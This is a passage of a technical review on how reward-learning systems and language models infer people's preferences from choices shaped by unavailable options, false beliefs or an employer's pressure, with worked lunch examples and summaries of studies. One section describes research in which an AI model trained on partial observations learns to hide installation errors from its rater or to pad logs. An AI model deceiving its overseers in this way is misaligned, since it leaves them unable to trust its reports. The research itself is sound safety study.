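|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +1.74 to +4.95, except Llama 3.1 8B at +0.62 |
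| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People judged the doctor who reported the fraud to be more dutiful and somewhat more hostile, but no more eager to help. Every model inferred that the doctor was more eager to help. People may have been discounting kindness as a motive because duty already explained the report. The study did not test this, and people may instead have thought that reporting a colleague isn't very helpful.

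A correlation over four averages is weak evidence. Llama's correlation was 0.92, although it rated the doctor who went to the newspaper almost the same as the one who kept quiet (4.08 and 4.09). Wu and Dreher recommend comparing the levels and spread of ratings and the relations between them, as well as their order. They used only one story and did not preregister their analysis. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, so current systems may attribute motives differently.

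The result is still a reason to ask about the worker's taste directly, because two observers could agree that she was sensible to obey her boss but disagree about whether she preferred the soup or the curry.

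## What reward-learning systems assume about the chooser

Someone who reads about the worker's lunch can decide how much her boss's order matters. In a reward-learning system, the designers make most of that decision in advance, when they write down a formula for how people choose. The usual formula is the softmax rule. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a general version that covers demonstrations, comparisons and corrections:

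$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r_\theta(\xi)]\big)}$$

Here c is the choice and C is the choice set. A course of events, ξ, has the reward r_θ(ξ), where θ is the set of weights the person puts on different features. The system has to infer these weights. The function ψ specifies which courses of events may follow from each choice, and 𝔼 averages the reward over them. β measures how consistently the person picks the best option, and was 1 in the lunch examples.

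The formula accounts for unavailable options through C, the list of options in the denominator, which the designers have to supply. If they include curry that had sold out, the system treats the worker as having freely chosen soup over curry and puts the probability that she prefers soup at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

To account for ignorance, ψ should describe what the person expected to happen, but designers often make it describe what actually happens. If the kitchen has swapped the labels, a system designed this way again gives 0.9, when the correct answer is 0.1.

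The model has no term for pressure. The boss's order changes what people do without changing C or ψ, so the system attributes its effect to the reward. Suppose a worker prefers curry by the usual 2.2, and the order adds 3.6 in favour of soup. She takes soup on 80% of days, and a system without information about the order infers that she prefers soup by 1.4. Observing more lunches makes it more certain of this estimate. When the boss leaves, the system will still predict soup on 80% of days, although she will take it on only 10%.

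Designers can add a term for the order, but this doesn't help if the order is always in force. The system can then infer only the sum of her preference and the pressure, which is 1.4. To separate the two, it needs some lunches without the order, or an independent estimate of how many people obey.

### Peanuts, lava and the wrong list

Freedman and colleagues illustrate a mistake about the choice set with a supermarket that sells two packets of peanuts. The cheaper packet holds more. A shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

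Freedman and colleagues leave the cheap packet out of her choice set. In this report's terms, the packet was in the set but she didn't know about it. The calculation is the same under either description.

If the person chooses an option that isn't on the system's list, the list is obviously wrong and the system can fall back on cautious behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied mistaken lists that do include her choice. They sorted these mistakes into five classes, according to whether her favourite option was available to her and how the real and assumed lists overlap. The table illustrates each class with an example about lunch.

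| Her favourite | Dishes open to her | Dishes on the system's list | Average regret in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Soup, curry, salad | Soup, curry | 0.04 |
| Soup | Soup, salad | Soup, curry, salad | −0.04 |
| Soup | Soup, salad | Soup, curry | −0.001 |
| Curry | Soup, salad | Soup, curry, salad | 0.23 |
| Curry | Soup, salad | Soup, curry | 2.06 |

The regret figures come from simulations in four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some of the squares. A simulated person picked the best route from a random set, and a robot used the formula to infer how much the person minded lava and how much each extra step mattered. Regret is the reward, by the person's own standards, that the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, and it is negative if the wrong list happened to work better.

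Each class had 24 trials, and the median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few trials with very high regret, up to 24.7. In the lunch version, the worker takes soup because the only alternative is salad. The system assumes the alternative was curry, which is actually her favourite, so it learns that she prefers soup to curry.

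In a similar example, a person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed the person was choosing between that route and several shorter ones with less lava. Since the person seemed to have chosen the worst option, the robot inferred that people like lava and long walks. When the route the person had rejected was added to the robot's list, the robot correctly inferred that people dislike lava, but still inferred that they like long walks.

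Suppose a worker who prefers curry finds only soup on the counter and takes it. If the system's list of her options is soup and curry, it will infer that she prefers soup, the reverse of her actual preference. Freedman and colleagues say that such a complete reversal can't happen if the list contains all the person's real options and she had more than one.

They also proved that some mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the worker would take soup whether or not curry was on the counter. If wrongly assuming that curry was there makes the robot's result worse, wrongly assuming that it wasn't there must improve the result by the same amount, because the robot sees the same choice of soup in both cases and the mistaken and correct beliefs are swapped. If both mistakes are equally common, the expected regret is zero.

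Neither condition is likely to hold in a canteen. Curry lovers would not take soup if curry was there. A system with no record of empty pots will always make the same mistake, listing too many dishes as available. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to designers whose records omit the circumstances of each choice.

A fifth gridworld tested a more realistic error. People tend to hear "goal" as "the place to finish", so the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. When the person took a long route through lava, the robot assumed that they had rejected the safe one and badly misjudged what they wanted. The regret was 0.666, about three times the average for random lists that contained all the real options but wrongly added the person's favourite.

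Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the system a long list of options when in doubt. This makes complete reversals rarer, and a list that was too long even helped slightly when the person's favourite was available. But if she loves curry and the curry pot is empty, the longer list is the harmful one. The system can't rule out this case in advance, because her favourite dish is what it is meant to infer.

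### When both options are on the screen

When chatbot developers train a reward model on comparisons, the denominator has only two terms, and both answers are known to have been available to the rater. The model still can't learn from a comparison how the rater values anything the two answers share. If both are rude, the choice doesn't show whether the rater minds rudeness, because it cancels out, as soup did on the menu of tomato and lentil soups.

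Unseen alternatives can matter when raters compare longer stretches of behaviour. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) describe two clips of a vehicle that earns points for collecting coins and reaching a destination. The vehicle earns more points in one clip but makes the best possible moves in the other. The standard formula ignores what the vehicle could have done and predicts that raters will prefer the clip with more points. A rival formula measures how far the vehicle in each clip falls short of the best it could have done, and Knox and others found in 2022 that this described people's judgments better. The difference between the formulas mostly disappears for chatbots, because developers usually train them on single answers.

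Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried to bring raters' choices closer to the formula by changing how people express their preferences, without changing the preferences themselves. Raters trained in a formula followed it closely, but in a follow-up experiment they failed to apply it to a new task. Rewording the question helped only in some settings.

A more serious problem is that raters may not know what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the rater's beliefs into the choice rule:

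$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')]\big)$$

The rater sees o and o′, which may be only part of what happened in each case. G gives the value of everything that happened, and B gives her beliefs about what happened, given what she saw. (BG)(o) is therefore the value she expects, and σ turns the difference between the two expected values into a probability. Standard training omits B, so the system learns how good the behaviour looks to her.

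In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the rater reads. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not attempting the installation 0. If the rater sees a log with no errors and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance of no attempt, she values it at −0.6. Standard training therefore scores hidden failures well above visible ones, and the assistant learns to hide its errors. If she put the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, she would value the same log at −5.4, below a visible failure, and training would no longer favor hiding errors.

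Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, so the rater suspects that the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long logs, which she dislikes, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues proved that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, these are the two ways to go wrong. If standard training favours worse behaviour over the best behaviour, the assistant must be making raters overestimate it more, or serving them less well in order to make them underestimate it less, or both.

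Including the rater's beliefs in the formula helps, but not always enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the rater's judgments determine only an average value for the two cases. This is true even if the system knows her beliefs exactly and sees unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues tested four settings with a simulated rater. Standard training failed in all four, while training that used the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck because, under their theory, the comparisons did not determine the answer.

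Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the remedy further. They recall a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball. Some raters watching the video thought the hand had grasped the ball, so they approved. If the system models this mistaken belief, it can count their approval as evidence that they want it to grasp the ball. The same correction applies to the swapped labels in the canteen.

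People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a machine did, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of broader features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. They also show that the system can use a looser model of these beliefs instead of an exact one, provided that the looser model can represent every set of values consistent with the true model and that the rater's judgments leave no ambiguity under it. They propose building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and they did not test the proposal.

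### Raters who follow orders

Raters are often in the same position as the worker whose boss has forbidden curry. Their employer tells them which answers to prefer and may not pay them if they disagree, but the standard formula has no term for this pressure. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) reports that crowdworkers faced with an ambiguous task tend to judge it from the client's point of view, and cites a finding that 94% have had work rejected or gone unpaid.

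Whether a rater's obedience matters depends on whose preferences the system is supposed to learn. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have authority because they represent the public. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An obedient rater's marks are then evidence of what the researchers want, but they become misleading if the company presents the result as what raters or the public prefer. In work that Anthropic also published in 2022, researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

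It is unclear how often raters mark an answer as better while privately thinking it worse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment because they knew their answers would train a system and wanted to teach it better norms. Their answers are therefore poor evidence of how much raters defer to an employer. Researchers could test this more directly by asking one group of raters which answer the guidelines favour and a similar group which answer they themselves prefer.

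Collecting more labels won't remove the effect of an instruction that all raters receive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If raters' working conditions push their judgments in random directions, the effects average out, but a lasting push in one direction stays in the average and the reward model learns it. They propose this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but report no results. The same mathematics applies to a guideline that raters dislike.

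Checking raters for consistency doesn't solve the problem either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no real preference, because people answer questions they have no opinion about. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This large effect is good evidence that some labels are mostly noise. But removing inconsistent raters won't remove a rater who consistently applies a rule she disagrees with.

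### Inferring the constraint

A system can try to infer which options were missing instead of asking designers for a complete list. In 2020 Scobee and Sastry did this with maximum likelihood, looking for the constraints that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Suppose a system knows that a worker chooses curry over soup 90% of the time when both are available, and she takes soup five days running. The probability of this is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, if curry was available each day, and 1 if it never was, so something almost certainly kept her from the curry.

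*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that alternates between two steps. The first trains a program to earn as much reward as possible within the constraints inferred so far. The second searches for the constraint that best separates where the program goes from where the expert goes. If the program keeps driving across a flower bed that the expert always avoids, the method treats the flower bed as off limits.

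Both steps take the reward as known. This is reasonable for a robot arm that must reach a target quickly, but in preference inference the reward is unknown. If the worker might prefer soup, her five lunches are less surprising, because a soup lover choosing freely would take soup all five times with probability 0.59.

A system can still do better by admitting that it doesn't know what was on the counter. Suppose it gives even odds that she prefers soup and, separately, even odds that the curry is always gone when she arrives. After five soup lunches, the probability that she prefers soup is

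$$\frac{0.59 + 1}{0.59 + 0.00001 + 1 + 1} \approx 0.61$$

A system that treated the lunches as free choices would put the odds at 59,049 to 1. If the system allows that curry may have been unavailable, the probability that she prefers soup falls to 0.53 after 20 soup lunches, because even a soup lover would probably have taken curry once or twice by then if she could. The longer she goes without taking curry, the more likely it is that she had no alternative.

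Recent work on constraint inference mostly concerns vehicles and robots. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and tests one that needs fewer on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. *ILCL* (2025) addresses constraints on the timing of actions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses learning from data that contain no unsafe behaviour. None of these methods can determine from avoidance alone why someone avoids an option, because an option that everyone obeys an order to avoid leaves the same record as one that is unavailable.

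### Inferring how she thinks the world works

A person may also know all her options but be wrong about where they lead. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy and colleagues proposed inferring from people's behaviour what they believe about dynamics, meaning how actions change the world. Actions that look foolish may be sensible given those beliefs. In the formula, this approach means replacing the designers' ψ with an estimate of the person's.

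In the case of the swapped labels, the system can't infer both what the worker believed and what she likes from her lunch alone. Watching her on an errand whose purpose is known would help. If a colleague asks her to fetch curry and she comes back with soup, she probably trusts the labels, and the system can use this to interpret her own lunch. But it has to assume that she still trusts the labels when she chooses that lunch, and she may not after opening the pot and finding soup.

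### Preferences and irrationality

Each of these remedies assumes that the person chooses sensibly given her options and beliefs, apart from some random error. A system might also try to learn how sensibly she chooses. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that this is impossible without further assumptions, because behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they fall short of getting it.

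In the softmax rule, for example, reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, whatever is on the menu. The same lunch choices therefore fit both a worker who prefers soup and usually takes what she prefers and a worker who prefers curry and usually takes what she likes less. No number of observed lunches can distinguish the two, and neither formula is noticeably simpler.

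We would all reject the second description because of what we already know about people. More ordinary cases are less obvious. Someone who eats curry every day and says she wishes she had soup may be giving in to temptation, or she may be saying what her doctor wants to hear. To tell which, an observer needs other evidence, such as what she chooses when she plans her lunch in advance.

Designers can make progress by allowing only certain kinds of error, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did with temptation and false beliefs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) takes this approach with language models playing games about shared resources. Its formula allows for short-sighted planning, repeating the previous action and occasional random moves. Estimating these tendencies together with the preferences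 predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning did.

The researchers had also told each model what to care about, using 24 different profiles, and the priorities they inferred broadly matched those instructions. This comparison is a more useful check than prediction, because a formula with all its signs reversed would predict equally well. It is harder to do with people because nobody has written down their priorities in advance.

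Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, proved that preferences can be easier to identify when people are unsure of the facts. They consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat a sick one. A doctor who minimises expected cost treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she treats at 30% but not at 20%, her c lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

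When the diagnosis is certain, every doctor treats the sick and sends the healthy home, so an observer can't learn from these decisions how a doctor weighs treating a healthy patient against missing a sick one. Laidlaw and Russell found that the number of decisions needed to learn this weighting, c, is proportional to 1/(p_c ε), where p_c measures how common borderline cases are and ε is the error the observer will accept. They extended the result to some doctors who use the available information imperfectly, for example by ignoring part of a patient's record.

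In the covered pots example, being unsure made the worker's choice less informative. Laidlaw and Russell's result differs because they assume that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities, while an observer in the canteen usually has to guess how sure the worker was.

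## What language models infer from other people's choices

Unlike a reward-learning system, a language model has no written rule for how people choose, so researchers have to infer its assumptions from how it interprets examples of people's choices.

### The 47 choices, two at a time

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the 47 choices among bags of candy or sets of electric shocks that Jern and colleagues had shown to students. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't rank all 47 at once, so the researchers showed every model two choices at a time and asked which more strongly suggested a preference for X. The 47 choices make 1,081 pairs, and the researchers ranked each choice by the number of comparisons it won. They shuffled the colours, the bags and the order of each pair so that a model could not just repeat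 the published result.

Each model did the task twice, once answering immediately and once reasoning step by step in writing before answering. The table shows how closely each model's rankings correlated with people's.

| Model (2024) | Candy, with reasoning | Candy, without | Shocks, with reasoning | Shocks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
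| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The students ranked the five single-bag choices last. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its correlation of 0.97 with their ranking meant that it could have placed those five only about eight places too high, if it ranked everything else in the students' order. So it treated taking the only bag on offer as poor evidence of a preference. With a correlation of 0.65, it could have placed them more than 30 places too high.

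Without reasoning, GPT-4o's candy ranking correlated more strongly with the rule that ranks a choice by how surprising it is (0.77) than with the students' ranking (0.65) or the full inverse model (0.59). That rule gets single bags right but overrates a choice among four bags that all contain X. GPT-4o's ranking may therefore have depended mainly on how many bags the person turned down, regardless of what was in them.

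Comparing pairs is an awkward way to test uninformative choices. The inverse model treats 13 of the 47 choices as no evidence about X, so the 78 comparisons among those 13 should end in ties, but the researchers discouraged ties to detect small differences. As with the students, a ranking can't show whether a model discounts by the right amount.

The models did worse on the shocks, as the students had. GPT-4o's ranking of the shocks was closer to the students' ranking (0.87) than to the inverse model's (0.74 at best), so GPT-4o may use some of the same rules of thumb as people. Neither version tests ignorance or pressure, because every chooser knew the options and nobody told them what to take.

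### Expecting people to choose too well

Liu and colleagues also had the models predict how people would choose between gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 or a 50% chance of $10, and compared the predictions with people's answers to 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it nearly always predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. Its predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, while people's choices correlated with it at 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to the ones people had made.

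An observer who overestimates how consistently people choose what they prefer will be too confident about their preferences. Suppose the observer thinks that the canteen worker takes the dish she prefers 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. After a free choice of soup, the observer will put the probability that she prefers soup at 0.99 instead of 0.9. If the observer also thinks the boss's order adds the usual 3.6 to the log odds of taking soup, they will expect only 27% of curry lovers to obey, and so will put the probability at 0.79 after she obeys, instead of 0.555. An observer who knows that 80% of curry lovers obey will avoid this second mistake.

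It isn't clear that the models make this mistake about lunch, because neither soup nor curry is the rational choice for everyone, whereas one gamble can have a higher average payoff than another. Liu and colleagues argue that people also overestimate how rational others are, which would explain why the models interpret choices as people do but predict them badly. In Jern and colleagues' third experiment, people expected others to be somewhat inconsistent, which suggests that this overestimate has limits.

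### Two causes of one effect

Experiments on explaining away come closer to the case of the boss's order, because they ask how far one cause should reduce belief in another. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, took their questions from a 2017 experiment by Rehder and Waldmann with 48 students. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion can each cause high socio-economic mobility. Suppose a society has high mobility. Learning that it has little interest in religion should make high urbanisation less likely, because the mobility already has an explanation. The amount of explaining away is the difference between two answers:

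$$EA = P(C_1{=}1 \mid E{=}1, C_2{=}0) - P(C_1{=}1 \mid E{=}1, C_2{=}1)$$

C₁ and C₂ are the causes and E is the effect, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Explaining away means judging one cause of an observed effect less likely after learning that the other is present. GPT-4o did this most, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the reverse, judging the other cause more likely.

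In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) put the same questions to more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models scored well above the students' average of about 0.1. Reasoning step by step increased the effect in many models. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced it in many, and reasoning then mostly restored it. The researchers also replaced the names of the causes with random strings of characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers under all these conditions, while the answers of smaller and older models varied more.

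More explaining away is not necessarily better. The researchers summarised each model's answers with a formula in which the causes work independently:

$$P(\text{no effect} \mid \text{both causes present}) = (1-b)(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause, if present, produces the effect, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces it. If a cause is absent, its bracket drops out. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If each cause always produces the effect when present and nothing else does, the correct amount of explaining away is 0.5. If each cause works 40% of the time and something unmentioned works 30% of the time, the correct amount is 0.1, the same as the students' average.

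The stories gave no such numbers. Most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient, while the students left more room for unmentioned ones. The instructions didn't say which was right. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle. Other research has found that people often explain away less than they should, but the gap between these students and the models is only weak evidence that the models reason better.

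### From urbanisation to a boss's order

The canteen example fits the same formula. The effect is taking soup, and the causes are a preference for soup and an order not to take curry. With b at 0.1, a preference strength of 0.89 and an order strength of 0.78, curry lovers under orders take soup 80% of the time and soup lovers under orders take it 98% of the time. This is the version of the lunch in which the order works on 78% of workers and leaves the rest free. The probability that she prefers soup is 0.90 without the order and 0.55 with it, so the correct amount of explaining away is 0.35. An observer who explained away by only 0.1 would still put the probability at 0.80 after she obeyed.

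The results with random strings suggest that the better models can apply this pattern to causes they know nothing about, which makes it more likely that they can apply it to orders and preferences. But the prompts in these experiments specify what causes what. In the canteen, the observer has to realise that an order makes people take soup and estimate how often it does. A model might explain away perfectly when given two labelled causes and still fail to identify the boss as a cause.

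Preferences may also be harder to explain away than urbanisation. People often mention a choice because it shows what someone likes, so a model trained on their writing could associate choosing soup with liking soup whatever the circumstances.

Ignorance often doesn't fit the explaining-away pattern. In this formula, learning of a second cause can at most return the probability of the first to its starting value. But if the kitchen has swapped the labels and the worker takes soup, the probability that the worker prefers soup should fall to 0.1, well below its starting value. Failing an explaining-away test therefore suggests that a model will misjudge the case of the boss's order, but passing one is only modest evidence that it will discount choices correctly.

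### Twelve Tenits or eleven Tanas

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, propose that models take the act of choosing as a sign of preference, even when it isn't one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In their first experiment, people chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, so they evidently liked Tenits. In the second, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone who wanted more money would have done even without liking Tenits more.

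The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability. In both experiments, they took the fixed sum more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen. The effect was about as large in the second experiment (0.72 standard deviations) as in the first, for which the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.82. The researchers also read GPT-4o's explanations from the second experiment and found that it had inferred a preference for the chosen currency every time.

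The people's choices in the second experiment were more informative than the researchers think. They chose 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas in one case, which rules out valuing a Tana more than about 1.5% above a Tenit. According to the prompt, people also tend to treat the two currencies differently. If they do, and they don't value Tanas noticeably more, they probably like Tenits more. The prompt also used the word "prefer" for each choice. Human readers might well have drawn the same conclusion, but the study had no human participants.

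A fairer test would omit the remark about treating the currencies differently and give only the fact that people took 12 Tenits when they could have had 11 Tanas. It would also have separate questions about what those people prefer and what the model would choose, because a model can copy a choice without inferring anything from it.

The candy results rule out the strongest version of the proposal, that GPT-4o treats every choice as an equally good sign of preference. In all 47 choices the person took a bag containing X, so GPT-4o would then have had no basis for ranking them, yet it put them in nearly the same order as the students did. A weaker version is still possible, in which GPT-4o can tell that one choice is better evidence than another but infers too much from each one on its own. The candy task always showed two choices side by side, which may have drawn attention to what each person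 had turned down, as contrast seemed to do for the children in Amemiya and colleagues' experiments.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that the models paid little attention to how much evidence there was. In another experiment, they told the models about people who disliked losses and people who sought gains in bets on a coin toss. The description influenced the models' own bets about equally whether it came from a study of 43 people or of 10,583. This experiment also tested copying rather than inference, but a model that overlooks sample size may overlook that an option was unavailable, such as curry when the pot was empty.

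### A language model that feeds a planner

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a language model to list possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each one. A short program then applied Bayes' rule to those estimates.

They tested the method on a story much like the one about the food trucks. Someone passes an open Chinese restaurant, continues until he can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, he probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second, but if it is open, his route suggests no such preference. The table shows the probability each method assigned to his preferring Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. This ranking was one of 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability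 of 5%.

| Method, using GPT-4o | Japanese restaurant closed | Japanese restaurant open |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Hybrid with Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 0.3% |

The two versions form a matched pair. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, whether the restaurant was open made almost no difference to its answers, and it ended up giving the best explanation a lower probability than it had at the start. Asking it to think step by step raised the 1.2% only to 11.9%. Two more elaborate prompting methods increased the estimated probability that the man preferred Chinese food, which is what someone would conclude from seeing only what he ate.

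Written reasoning therefore helped GPT-4o much less here than with the candy. A further experiment with ten routes, which compared each method's answers with those of an ideal Bayesian observer, suggests why. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the observer's at only 0.26 when it reasoned in its own way. The correlation was 0.94 when GPT-4o considered each hypothesis separately and the program did the calculation, and 0.97 when GPT-4o did the calculation itself from the same kind of estimates. So it could do the arithmetic, but it didn't work out unprompted what someone with each possible preference would have done. The weaker GPT-3.5 did need the program, and its correlation fell from 0.62 to about zero when it did the calculation itself.

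In another story from the same paper, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and has watched her eat lunch four times. Alice chooses Thai food when there are plenty of restaurants nearby. The other three meals are weak evidence of her tastes, because she eats one in a food court, one in a small town with only fast food and donuts, and one on a day when she is ill and needs something plain. The language model alone gave a 62% chance that Alice likes comfort food, cheap meals or simple home cooking. It gave 5% to Thai or Indian food, two of her real favourites, while the hybrid gave them 37%.

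This story directly tests whether a model takes availability into account when reading ordinary prose, and the model failed without the added structure. But it is only one story, and the hybrid gave Indian food almost the same probability of being Alice's favourite (18.5%) as Thai food (18.9%), although Thai was the only one she had chosen.

### How the hybrids compare with people

Gelpí and colleagues had no human answers for their restaurant stories, but they did compare the hybrid with people on an existing test of inferring what someone wants as she looks for objects in a flat. People got 74.0% of the questions right, GPT-4 34.0%, and the hybrid built on GPT-4 67.5%. The hybrid scored 80.4% and people 65.0% when the person searching had just updated her beliefs. When she held a false belief, the hybrid scored 46.6%, people 76.7%, and GPT-4 alone 42.7%. Adding the planner therefore helped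 little with false beliefs, the kind of ignorance most like the swapped labels.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gave the language model a larger role. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and pictures for a task and writes a small program describing the scene, the possible actions, and what the character can see and want. A planner then uses that program to infer the character's beliefs and desires from its actions. The researchers tested this on the 78 original food-truck animations. The table shows each system's correlation with people's average ratings, including that of the model Baker and colleagues wrote by hand.

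| System | Beliefs | Desires |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gemini writes the program and answers without the planner | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Gemini writes the program and the planner answers | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hand-written model (2017) | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The hybrid matched the hand-written model on beliefs but not on desires. Misreading the pictures was not the only cause of GPT-4o's and Gemini's poor scores, since Gemini did no better when it had its own written description of the scene but had to draw the conclusions itself. OpenAI o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored well above both but below the hybrid.

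In another task, a player has to unlock doors to reach one of four gems. Some pairs of items show the same movements but differ in one rule, such as whether keys can be reused. In one example, the player walks past a nearby key and heads for another. When keys worked only once, people thought gem B was the most likely goal, because a player after any other gem would have taken the nearer key. When keys could be reused, they thought gems A and B were about equally likely. The hybrid made the same adjustment. o3 got both cases wrong, rating the two gems about equally when keys worked only once and favouring gem B when they could be reused.

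Across all the mazes, o3 was much closer to the hybrid. It correlated better with people than the hybrid did in two of the five versions and worse in the other three, with the largest gap when keys could be reused (0.52 compared with 0.75). Each version had only 20 participants before exclusions, so small differences mean little.

Both hybrids still depend on the language model for the most important facts. In the canteen, the language model would have to detect that the curry pot is empty before the planner could leave curry out of the choice set. It would also have to estimate how many curry lovers obey the boss, and the planner's precise calculations would not correct an error in that estimate.

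### What the tests cover

The table compares the tests by the conditions they vary.

| Test | Availability | Ignorance | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 choices, Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Explaining away, Dettki and colleagues | No | No | Only as an unnamed kind of cause |
| Currencies, Yechiam and Tarabeih | No, only unequal amounts | No | No |
| Restaurants, Gelpí and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
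| Alice's lunches, Gelpí and colleagues | Yes | No | No, though she is ill once |
| Food trucks, Ying and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these tests varies all three conditions, and none includes an order, a threat or a reward. The restaurant and food-truck tests also combine availability with ignorance, because the person sets out without knowing what is open or present, so a low score can't show which of the two a model mishandled.

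All of these tests except the 2026 explaining-away study used models from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Potash's results suggest that the best recent models would at least get the arithmetic right, since their probability judgments were nearly consistent with one another. The results don't show whether the models would take account of an empty pot or a boss's order if nobody pointed it out.

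### Tests with similar names

Several experiments on language models use terms from attribution research to measure something else. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three models to explain successes and failures. For example, the models could attribute a win in a mathematics competition to effort, ability, an easy task or luck. The researchers added the probabilities of the first two explanations, subtracted those of the last two, and compared the results across genders, nationalities, races and religions. They found that the models credited some groups more readily than others.

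This is a test of social bias, and neither version requires the model to infer what anyone wanted. Winning a competition isn't a choice in the way that picking a soup is, and the stories don't state how hard the task was, so there is no correct amount to discount. One version adds an observer who explains the result, and measures how much the observer's opinion and identity sway the model. In psychology, the actor–observer asymmetry is people's tendency to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's.

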